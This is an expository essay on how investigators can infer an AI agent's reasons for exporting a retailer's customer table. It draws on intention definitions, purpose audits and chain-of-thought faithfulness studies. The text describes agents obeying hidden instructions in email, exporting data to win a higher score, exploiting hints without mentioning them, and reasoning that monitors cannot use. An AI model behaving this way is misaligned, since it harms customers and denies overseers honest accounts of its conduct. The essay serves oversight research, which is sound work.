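A defender of Dennett can reply that people have mechanisms too. A complete account of the neurons in Van Buren's brain would not show that he ran the search for some reason other than money, because both explanations can be true of the same event. The argument about training data is also weaker for an agent than for a model that only completes text. An agent has to deal with the result of each tool call, and when it changes course after a failed query, it is responding to something that happened. The mechanist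 can answer that a person's reasons stay the same across many situations, while a model's apparent reason may disappear when someone rewords the prompt. How often this happens is an empirical question, and it probably varies by model and task.

Each view has a drawback for an investigator. The intentional stance makes it easy to find a sensible reason for the export, but several may fit equally well, which is the situation Davidson's argument began from. Dennett could answer that the agent's behavior in other situations will usually favor one of them, and that if no possible behavior would, there is no further fact to discover. A purely mechanistic explanation, such as a list of every multiplication that led to the export, would fully explain it, but the retailer could not use that list to decide whether to filter its email or change its scoring.

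The retailer needs only a modest sense of "motivating reason", in which a reason is a goal that the export was meant to achieve and without which the agent would have done something else. A model can have reasons in this sense even if it has no conscious experience and nothing quite like human belief.

### A definition of intention that observers can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines intention by comparing the action an agent chose with another it could have chosen. Under this definition, the agent intended to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

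In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurance money were coming anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were certain to destroy the car, he would still want to start it, so destroying the car was a side effect. The definition also covers means to an end. If a robot resists being switched off because it wants to finish fetching coffee, it intends to stay on.

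The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram in which arrows show what depends on what. It contains the agent's decision, facts about the world that the decision may influence, and the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. The model represents the world as the agent takes it to be. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's decision for each situation it might observe. In slightly simplified notation, the main condition is:

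$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y \leftarrow \pi}]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility $U$ under $\pi$, the policy it followed. The right side is its expected utility under an available alternative $\hat{\pi}$, with the outcomes in the set $Y$ held at the values they would have had under $\pi$. The agent intended the outcomes in $Y$ if the condition holds and no smaller set would satisfy it. To exclude luck, the full definition holds these outcomes fixed only in particular circumstances. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the app did not intend the extra viewing time, because the user would have "watched" whatever it showed.

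Suppose, with invented numbers, that resolving ticket 4471 is worth 10 to the retailer's agent, a bonus for a full answer is worth 5, and the extra steps for exporting the table subtract 1. The agent gets 14 if it exports the table, which resolves the ticket and earns the bonus, and 10 if it looks up the one order, which resolves the ticket without the bonus.

| Outcome guaranteed | Value of looking up one order | At least 14? | Intended by exporting? |
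|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket is resolved | 10 | No | No |
| The agent earns the bonus | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Customers' data is exposed | 10 | No | No |

Guaranteeing that the ticket is resolved makes no difference, since the lookup resolves it anyway. The agent therefore exported the table to earn the bonus, and exposing the data was a side effect. This conclusion uses a narrow notion of intent, which lawyers call direct intent. The broader one, indirect intent, also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow.

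No one can determine an agent's utilities from its transcript, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition of intention. An agent intended an outcome if it acts differently when an observer ensures that the outcome will happen regardless of what the agent does. They prove that this definition agrees with the utility-based one for an agent that picks the best available policy under every such intervention and prefers its actual policy to the alternative only when the actual policy is strictly better.

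The behavioral test can distinguish goals that normally produce the same behavior. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on these levels runs to the end, which looks like an attempt to get the coin. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped running to the end when the coin was nearby.

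Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an early OpenAI model that has since been far surpassed. They told it to make a user say "banana" once, and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

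### Where the test can mislead

In another, stranger example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the researchers added a line in which the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user claimed to know how.

Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the added line named the explosive, or it may have recognized this all along and the added line changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In both readings, the added line did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a serious problem for experiments on language models, because an experimenter usually changes the situation by changing the text, which can also affect what the model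 takes to be true and what it aims at.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the definition. It assumes that the agent adapts well to changes in its environment, and it is unclear how far this is true of language models. It also requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's. The behavioral version applies to any system that adapts, so a thermostat that turns off the heating in a warm room would count as intending warmth. Ward and colleagues answer that the term "intention" is more appropriate the better a system can be modeled as a rational agent, which brings back much of the dispute over Dennett.

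The definition of intention given by Ward and colleagues handles only some deviant causal chains. They discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle, so under the definition he did not intend the death, which is the correct result. But the formal model starts from a decision, so it can't help with the climber, where the question is whether he decided to let go at all. For the same reason, an investigator would have to rule out a harness bug like the one imagined earlier before applying the test to the export.

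### Would the agent have exported the table anyway?

The retailer could first test whether the agent would still have exported the table if the ticket had not needed it. It could run the agent on a copy of ticket 4471 that already contains the missing parcel's order and tracking records, with a dummy customer table in place of the real one. If the agent answers the customer without exporting anything, the need for information was probably at least part of its reason. If it still exports the table, that need was not a sufficient reason.

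If the agent kept exporting the table, several explanations would remain. It might be responding to an employee's request, hidden text in an email or the prospect of a bonus, any of which could lead it to export the table however complete the ticket was. The retailer could test for the bonus by guaranteeing the top score whatever the agent does, and for the employee's request by telling the agent that the employee already has the table.

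If the retailer removes the hidden text from the email and the exports stop, the text was a cause, but the retailer still doesn't know what the agent was trying to achieve by obeying it. The agent may have mistaken the text for an instruction from the retailer, or it may have thought the export was a step in helping the customer. Similarly, labeling the table as live data tests whether the agent was mistaken about the table, not what it was trying to achieve.

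When either of two reasons would be enough for an agent to act, testing them one at a time can miss both. Suppose the agent values helping the customer and earning the bonus at 3 each, can achieve either only by exporting, and loses 1 by exporting. If the retailer guarantees one outcome, the agent still gains by exporting for the other, so separate tests would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. If the retailer guarantees both, the agent has nothing to gain by exporting and stops. The definition handles this case because $Y$ can contain several outcomes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ward and colleagues concede that checking all of them is infeasible in practice.

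The model may also choose differently on two runs with the same text, so a single run on the altered ticket would prove little. The retailer would have to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent exported the table. Even a large difference would show only what the agent tends to respond to, and the retailer would still have to infer from that what happened in the run at 02:14.

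## Stated purposes and how to check them against conduct

The retailer would have less to infer if the agent had to state a purpose with every request and the permission system stored it in the log. The entry for ticket 4471 might then include the line "purpose: resolve the customer's complaint". How useful this line is depends on who writes it and whether anyone can check it.

Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. At the retailer, the employee knows why the ticket needs an answer but may not know that the agent is about to export anything. The harness can reliably copy the ticket number into the purpose field, but this only identifies the task. The agent could write a purpose for each call, but its purpose is what is in doubt.

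### Purposes as labels

Database researchers developed purpose-based access control to enforce privacy promises, such as a hospital's promise to use medical records only for treatment and billing. Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* describes a version in which each piece of data carries labels for its intended purposes, and privacy officers can also prohibit particular purposes. A customer's email address might carry the label "shipping" and a prohibition on "marketing".

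The system also needs to know the purpose of each request. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) discusses a design that determines the purpose from the user's role. An administrator decides which purposes belong to which roles, so users can't lie about their purpose, but someone in a treatment role can still open a record out of curiosity. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) verifies the purpose using attributes of the user and the situation.

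In another design, the Hippocratic database, the requester claims a purpose. Software compares the request with earlier requests that claimed the same purpose and flags it if it looks unusual. Tschantz and colleagues object that this method can miss violations and flag legitimate requests. If the retailer's agent had exported the customer table on every earlier ticket, one more export would look normal.

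According to *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013), the privacy literature had mostly treated purposes as "opaque labels with little or no semantics". A system can check that two labels match without defining what makes an access serve the stated purpose.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets a clinician override a denial in an emergency. The clinician typically enters a reason, and the hospital reviews the access later.

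Hospitals also commonly let many more staff open a record than need to, and look for misuse in the access log afterwards. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, explain that precise rules are hard to maintain when residents and medical students may change departments every week, and that a wrong denial can interfere with a patient's care.

The compliance office can check a clinician's stated reason, but only after the access. Fabbri and LeFevre think that typing a reason for every access would place a large burden on staff. They also report that reviews often begin with a complaint or focus on famous patients. (Hospital employees improperly opened Britney Spears's record in 2008.)

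An agent can easily write a reason for every call, so the retailer can require one without burdening staff. But the retailer can't assume that an agent will hesitate to record a false reason, as a person might.

### Agent systems that record intent

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) presents reusable designs for agent software. One of them, the "action audit trail", is supposed to record both what the agent did and why it decided to act. Yu's sample code stores the time, session, function name, whether the entry marks a start or an error, and any error details, but it has no field for the agent's reason.

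Chernov (2026) proposes a much fuller record in *Brain API*. A user or program submits an intent, such as "Prepare a regulatory report for dataset D". Brain API lists the services and tools that could fulfill it, removes those that break a policy, ranks the rest and selects one. In Chernov's example, it removes a summarization service hosted in the United States because of a rule about where data may go, and a cheaper cloud model because of a rule about personal data.

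Brain API then stores a "decision artifact". By Chernov's definition, this contains the intent, the policy versions, the context, the candidates, the selected plan, the rejected alternatives with the cause of each rejection, and the grounds for the final choice. Chernov tested a prototype on published Kubernetes policies and compared its records with the log of an ordinary admission controller, which accepts or rejects one proposed object at a time. The comparison used six questions that an auditor might ask:

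| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which capability served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

On average, the decision artifact contained answers to 6.0 questions and the admission log to 2.0. Chernov chose the questions, and two of them are about alternatives that an admission controller never receives. More impressively, for the last question, Chernov re-derived all ten decisions tested from their artifacts alone.

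None of the six questions covers why the submitter wanted the task done. The submitter writes the intent, and Brain API checks the submitter's identity, the intent's format and whether the submitter is authorized to make it, but not whether the stated goal is the real one. The prototype's artifact does not contain the goal, only an identifier for the intent.

Brain API could still help with ticket 4471 if the agent submitted "find out where the parcel is" and Brain API chose the export over a lookup of one order. The artifact would then explain that choice, because Brain API made it. If the agent instead submitted "export the customer table for ticket 4471", the artifact would explain only how Brain API carried out the export, and the retailer would still have to find out why the agent asked for it.

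### What makes an action serve a purpose

To test a stated purpose against conduct, an auditor needs to know what conduct the purpose would produce. Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. An action can therefore be for treatment even if it fails to cure the patient. If the person who took the action was planning for something else, it is not for treatment, even if it happens to cure the patient.

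Tschantz and colleagues tested this definition with survey answers from 187 people. The participants read about a case worker who sent a patient's record to a specialist, under a rule that allowed this only for treatment. In one version, the case worker planned to treat the patient but the specialist failed, and 95 percent said that the case worker had obeyed the rule. In another, the case worker planned only to cut the hospital's costs but the specialist succeeded, and 71 percent said that the case worker had not obeyed it. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning the plans explicitly in the questions may have influenced the answers.

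Their audit compares what someone did with what an ideal planner would have done for the stated purpose. Unlike the behavioral test that Ward and colleagues proposed for intention, it needs no new runs. The auditor builds a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations (states), the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what follows. The purpose determines the reward, a number for how well each action serves it. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards is:

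$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s,a)(s')\,V^*(s')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $t(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows, and $V^*(s')$ is the best value achievable from there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action fails the audit if another action available in the same state has a higher value. It also fails if it is redundant, meaning the auditee could have stopped at that point without losing anything.

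In the main example from Tschantz and colleagues, a physician takes an X-ray and can send it to a private practice that the physician owns. The hospital allows such referrals only for treatment. Nine times out of ten, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis. Sending it to the practice in those cases delays the diagnosis without improving it, so the referral was not for treatment. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it to the practice is the best way to reach a diagnosis, but a physician who wanted the fee would send it too. The audit is then inconclusive, and the physician has what they call "tenable deniability".

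### An audit of ticket 4471

Suppose the retailer's agent had stated that it exported the table to close ticket 4471. For simplicity, assume that reading one record and exporting the table are each certain to close the ticket, and ignore discounting. The values are again invented. Closing the ticket is worth 10, and the time and computing used subtract 1 for reading one record and 4 for exporting the table.

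Reading the record is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, and exporting the table is worth 10 − 4 = 6. An agent planning only to close the ticket would have read the record instead, so the export does not fit the stated purpose.

Now suppose that the lookup tool was failing that night and reading one record took so many attempts that it cost 5. Reading the record would be worth 5 and exporting the table still 6, so the export would fit the stated purpose. It might also fit the purpose of earning a high score. If a full answer based on the whole table earns 12 and an answer based on one record earns 6, the complete comparison is:

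| Purpose | Cost of reading one record | Value of reading | Value of exporting | Does the export fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the ticket | 1 | 9 | 6 | No |
| Close the ticket | 5 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Earn a high score | 1 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Earn a high score | 5 | 1 | 8 | Yes |

If the lookup tool is failing, the export fits both purposes and the audit is inconclusive. If the tool is working, the export fits only the prohibited purpose, the score. Tschantz and colleagues would have auditors focus on such cases, where an action fits a prohibited purpose and no permitted one.

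### Why the audit can refute a purpose but not confirm it

Let $B(p)$ be the set of behaviors an ideal planner could produce for purpose $p$, and let $b$ be the logged behavior.

- If $b$ is not in $B(p)$, an ideal planner would not have produced it for $p$ alone. The audit refutes the stated purpose.
- If $b$ is in $B(p)$, the auditee may have acted for $p$. But $b$ may also be in $B(p')$ for some other purpose $p'$.

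An auditor could confirm a purpose only by ruling out every other purpose, and nobody has a complete list of them. An authorization entry can't show a motive for the same reason. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) write in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that an auditor "can never be sure of the purposes behind an action".

An audit can, however, show that someone obeyed a rule against acting for a particular purpose. If the lookup tool was working and the agent read only the one record, it was not planning for a high score, because the export would have scored 8 and the lookup 5.

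Tschantz and colleagues think it matters little that an audit cannot confirm a permitted purpose, since the audited party is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons. That seems reasonable for enforcing a privacy rule, but the retailer also wants to predict what the agent will do once the lookup tool works again. An agent that wants to close tickets will probably go back to reading one record, while one that wants high scores will probably keep exporting the table.

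A refutation shows only that the auditee did not act for the stated purpose alone. Tschantz and colleagues note that most auditees have several purposes and choose plans that serve as many of them as possible. If the lookup tool were working, an agent that wanted both to close the ticket and to earn a high score would get 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 from reading the record and 10 + 12 − 4 = 18 from exporting the table. It would therefore export the table, and its statement that it wanted to close the ticket would be true but incomplete.

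### When a bad plan looks like a bad purpose

The audit assumes that the auditee plans perfectly. Suppose the agent wanted only to close the ticket but misread the lookup tool's description and concluded that the tool could not find parcels. Its export was part of a plan to close the ticket, so by the definition the export was for that purpose. The audit would still reject the stated purpose, because 6 is less than 9.

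Tschantz and colleagues accept that their model sets unrealistically high standards for people, and they hope to replace it with better models of human planning. An auditor of AI agents would need a model of the mistakes agents make, which may differ from human mistakes.

An auditor could allow for mistakes by accepting any action whose value is within a set margin of the best action's. With a margin of 3, the export would pass. But the same export would also pass if the agent wanted a high score and falsely stated that it wanted to close the ticket.

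The auditor can also make mistakes. In the example, reading a record and exporting the table both close the ticket, so the result depends only on whether reading costs less. An auditor who did not know that the lookup tool was failing would wrongly reject an honest statement. If the costs included the harm of exposing customers' data, an agent that mistook the table for a test copy would underestimate the cost of exporting it. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a later paper by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, uses models in which the auditee cannot observe the whole situation. These could represent such a mistake, but the auditor would first have to find out what the agent believed.

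Building the model is therefore much of the work, and Tschantz and colleagues say their method is not yet ready for organizations with complex policies. They also show how an organization can use the method before anyone acts, by auditing simulated behavior and writing a simpler rule based on the results. In their example, a physician can read the record of someone who may become a patient or study general medical literature. In simulations where each such person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to seek treatment, reading a record was justified only if it improved that person's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying improved everyone's. A hospital could therefore prohibit physicians from reading such records unless they have reason to think the person is much more likely than average to seek care.

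The retailer could similarly allow full exports only when the lookup tool is failing. The permission system could enforce that rule without requiring the agent to state a purpose.

### Explanations from other records

Fabbri and LeFevre's software searches the rest of a hospital's database for a connection between the patient and the employee who opened the record, without relying on the employee's stated purpose. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why Dr. Dave opened her record. A nurse's access may need a longer connection, such as the nurse working with Dr. Dave, who had an appointment with Alice. Fabbri and LeFevre call each general pattern of this kind an explanation template, and one template can explain many accesses.

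The researchers tested the method on one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System. The log contained about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They also had data on appointments, visits, documents, laboratory tests, medications and radiology.

The basic templates explained 90 percent of the accesses. But most accesses were repeats, and one template counts an access as explained if the same user has opened the same record before. Templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only 11 percent of first-time accesses, partly because these entries usually name the doctor but not the nurses.

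To fill this gap, the software used the first six days of the log to group employees who opened the same patients' records. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94 percent of all accesses on the seventh day. When the researchers also added laboratory, medication and radiology data and used templates the software found automatically, those templates explained about 73 percent of that day's first-time accesses.

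The 94 percent figure overstates how much the method reveals about motives. If an employee opens a neighbor's record twice out of curiosity, the method counts the first access as an explanation for the second. To measure false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre added fake accesses that paired users with patients at random. Real snoopers don't choose at random, and someone who looks up a colleague may well work with that colleague's doctor. Even an appointment shows only that the doctor had a good reason to open the record, not that the doctor opened it for that reason.

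The method improves on a stated purpose because much of its evidence comes from someone other than the person under audit. A clerk who schedules an appointment usually has no stake in whether a later access looks legitimate. The method also leaves fewer accesses to examine closely, although 6 percent of 4.5 million would still be about 270,000 a week.

At the retailer, the database links the agent to ticket 4471, the ticket to the customer who complained, and that customer to one row of the customer table. The database has no such links from the agent to the other customers. An audit of this kind would therefore find no explanation for the agent's access to the other rows, whatever purpose the agent had stated.

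## Chain of thought as evidence of reasons

Before the retailer's agent requested the export, the model wrote a chain of thought, which may give the agent's reasons even though nobody asked for them. The model could draw on that text when it wrote the tool call, so the chain of thought may have helped to produce the export, whereas a purpose field only informs the permission system. If the retailer still has the text, it has to decide how far to believe it.

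### Four properties of reasoning text

Reasoning text can have any of four properties:

- Plausible text gives a reader a sensible account of the action.
- Faithful text matches what in fact produced the action.
- Causally used text made a difference, so that with other text in its place the agent would have acted differently.
- Monitorable text lets an observer predict or detect a particular behavior.

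Suppose the agent writes that it needs the whole customer table because the customer may have ordered under several names. Most readers would accept this explanation. But if hidden text in an email led the agent to export the table, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

The same sentence might still have helped cause the export, even though it doesn't mention the email that led the model to write it. Perhaps the hidden text in the email led the model to write the sentence, and the model would not have requested the export without first writing it.

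Faithful text, on the other hand, may have no effect on what the agent does. In history A, the agent might write that it will run an export because the employee asked for one. This is true, but the employee's request is also in the prompt, so the agent would probably have run the export without writing the note.

A chain of thought can be monitorable even when it is false. Suppose the agent cites a company policy that doesn't exist, and does so on every ticket with hidden text and on no others. A monitor that searches for the invented policy would catch every attack. If the chain of thought were accurate but written in an unreadable mixture of languages, the monitor couldn't use it to catch any attacks.

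### Hint tests

A hint test checks whether a model mentions something that changed its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed them without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 models with downloadable weights, in four steps:

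1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have another model read the chain of thought and judge whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the text acknowledges the hint. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, which took 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the text acknowledged them in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. It also depended on the hint. (The table omits a sixth kind, which reordered the options and which the judge did not assess.)

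| Hint | What the model reads | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone got this from the answer key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

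The percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is higher, at 74.8 percent, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgment. The choice of judge also affects the rates. When Young scored the same cases with keyword rules and a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent.

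Some of the cases where the model doesn't mention the hint may not be unfaithful. A model that is unsure of its answer might change it whenever the wording changes, and would sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance. The test would attribute that switch to the hint and score the model as unfaithful for not mentioning an influence that didn't exist.

The grader hint is the closest to history D, in which the agent expected a fuller answer to earn a higher score. Given the 77.7 percent rate for that hint, an agent may well write about a scoring rule it notices during a run. It probably won't if it acquired the habit of giving fuller answers in training. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a hint earned reward, and the models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

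### What silence is worth

Suppose the chain of thought for ticket 4471 doesn't mention any instruction in an email. Let $a$ be the share of runs driven by such an instruction in which the text mentions it, and $b$ the share of other runs in which the text mentions it anyway. The likelihood ratio for a silent text is then:

$$\frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{driven by the email})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{not driven by it})} = \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

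For simplicity, let $b$ be 0. If $a$ is 0.9, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the email multiplies the odds that the email was the cause by 0.1. If $a$ is 0.25, the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it multiplies those odds by 0.75, which changes them little.

A mention has a ratio of $a/b$, so it is strong evidence only if agents rarely mention instructions that they don't follow. An agent that summarizes every email would have a high $b$, so its mention of the instruction would show little more than that it had read the email.

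### Intervention tests

Hint tests check for a cause that the chain of thought leaves out, while intervention tests change the chain of thought and check whether that affects what follows. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran intervention tests on Claude models. They cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with filler. How much the answers depended on the chain of thought varied considerably by task.

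Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed a version that works as follows:

1. Take a question that the model answers correctly in at least three written steps.
2. Alter one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7.
3. Delete everything after the altered step.
4. Make the model continue from there, and compare the new answer with the old one.

The model may ignore the altered step, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Following it is the clearest sign that the text causally affected the answer. Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, and fewer from each of two other small models. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

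| Questions | Gemma's accuracy without errors | Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On easy math, Gemma almost always reached the right answer however a reasoning step was altered. It relied more on the written reasoning as questions got harder. The kind of alteration explains little of this increase, since changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9 percent of cases on school math and 64.5 percent on harder arithmetic. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason, followed errors much less often than Gemma.

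The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma followed the error in 24 percent of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. The order of the three kinds of question stayed the same.

A model may ignore an altered step even if the original step was faithful because, as Jia and Mu point out, it may have done the same calculation internally and written it down accurately. Their test measures only whether the text affects the answer.

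Even this can be hard to measure, because changing the text may disturb the model in ways that are unrelated to its content. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. When Mendi and Bent cut off the model's reasoning halfway, 27.7 percent of its decisions changed, which seems to show that the decisions depended on the missing half.

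They then replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, and 40.3 percent of the decisions changed. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak at almost every moment, including 98.9 percent of those when it should have stayed silent, and any disruption of its reasoning pushed it back toward speaking. The fair comparison is therefore between keeping half of the real reasoning and keeping none, and keeping half preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions. The content did matter, but less than the first result suggested.

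The same experiment shows that turning reasoning on just to get an explanation can change the behavior being explained. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B missed 57.9 percent of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 2.6 percent with reasoning off. If the retailer's agent had made the export with reasoning off, a second run with reasoning on might show how an agent that behaves very differently makes decisions.

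### When the model needs the text

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative even when it fails tests of faithfulness. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made a related point, summarized by Young, that a monitor only needs text that correlates with the behavior it is looking for, not text that exactly mirrors the model's internal computation.

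The strongest reason to expect such a correlation is how models compute. An ordinary language model produces each word by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down and reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model has to put some of its reasoning into text when a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps. If a model's layers could carry out 10 such steps and a plan needed 35, the model would have to write down at least three intermediate results.

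Jia and Mu's findings fit this argument, because the models they tested relied more on the text when the questions were hard. Jia and Mu worry that on hard questions a monitor has little time to intervene before the model acts on a bad step. That matters less to an investigator, who reads the text afterwards.

The argument applies best to behavior that takes a lot of reasoning, such as sabotaging a project over many steps while avoiding detection. It is much weaker for simple behavior. An agent can obey one line in an email, assume that a table is a test copy, or follow a habit from training without long reasoning. The export for ticket 4471 was a single call with a few arguments, and the agent didn't need to write anything down in any of the four histories behind it, except possibly in History D, if it first had to work out a complicated scoring rule.

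Even when a model has to reason in writing to complete a task, it needs to write only the intermediate results. It can work out in writing which tables to join and how to export them without ever writing what the export is for. Models can also do more without written reasoning as they improve, so a later model may be able to carry out a plan in its head that an earlier one had to write out.

### From quiz answers to tool calls

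Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, whereas an agent chooses actions, and much of what influences it comes through tools.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested whether an agent's commands depend on its reasoning. The agents had to archive log files without moving locked ones. Occasionally, a background program locked or unlocked a file and announced which one, but not its new state, so the agent had to work out the state from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete files, compared with about 2 percent with reasoning. Filler text did not produce this improvement.

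Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and swapped the reasoning between them. Neither of the two models they tested moved the locked file when the history kept its original reasoning. When that reasoning was replaced with reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as when the file really was unlocked (45 and 41). The agents acted on the reasoning even though the history still showed that the file was locked.

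In another test, the researchers edited only the statements in the agent's reasoning about whether the file was locked. This changed what the agent did in just one pair. The command seems to depend on the plan the reasoning reaches, not on the individual facts stated along the way. So if the retailer found the words "this is a test copy" in the chain of thought, it could not assume that the export depended on them. The agent might still have exported the table if that sentence had been reversed and the plan left unchanged.

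The swap experiment shows that reasoning can control a tool call, at least in two small models and a simple file system. It can't show that the reasoning was faithful. In the swapped runs, the experimenters supplied the text that determined the agent's action, and nothing in the text indicated this.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) adds that agents usually carry out the decisions they state, and that the failure occurs one step earlier, when they draw the wrong conclusion from reasoning they have just written. An investigator could therefore find a stated decision that matches the export below several paragraphs of reasoning against it. The reasoning can even contain an explicit warning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a signal for cases in which a model writes about a risk and then makes the forbidden tool call.

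For history B, the more important question is whether agents write about influences that reach them through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and other text, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, reveals the user's politics. This text either summarizes the user's views or consists of raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

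The researchers counted how often the answer followed the user's preference (the cue-following rate, $C$) and how often, in those cases, the reasoning recorded a decision to do so (the verbalized commitment rate, $V$). Merely mentioning the user's politics did not count. The share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference without such a record is:

$$U = C(1-V)$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning does not record the decision in 40 percent of those, then $U$ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

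In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came from a user message. It also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap in $V$ between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in $U$ for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less informative about user messages.

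Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, try to detect the tailored answers. They measured its success by the probability that it rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer helped slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but did not detectably help when the preference came from a tool.

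This is discouraging for the retailer, since the malicious email in history B is raw material that reaches the agent through a tool. The comparison isn't exact, though. The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so they tested how models answer after reading a tool's output, not which tools the models choose. A preference a model picks up from someone's emails is also subtler than an order to export a table.

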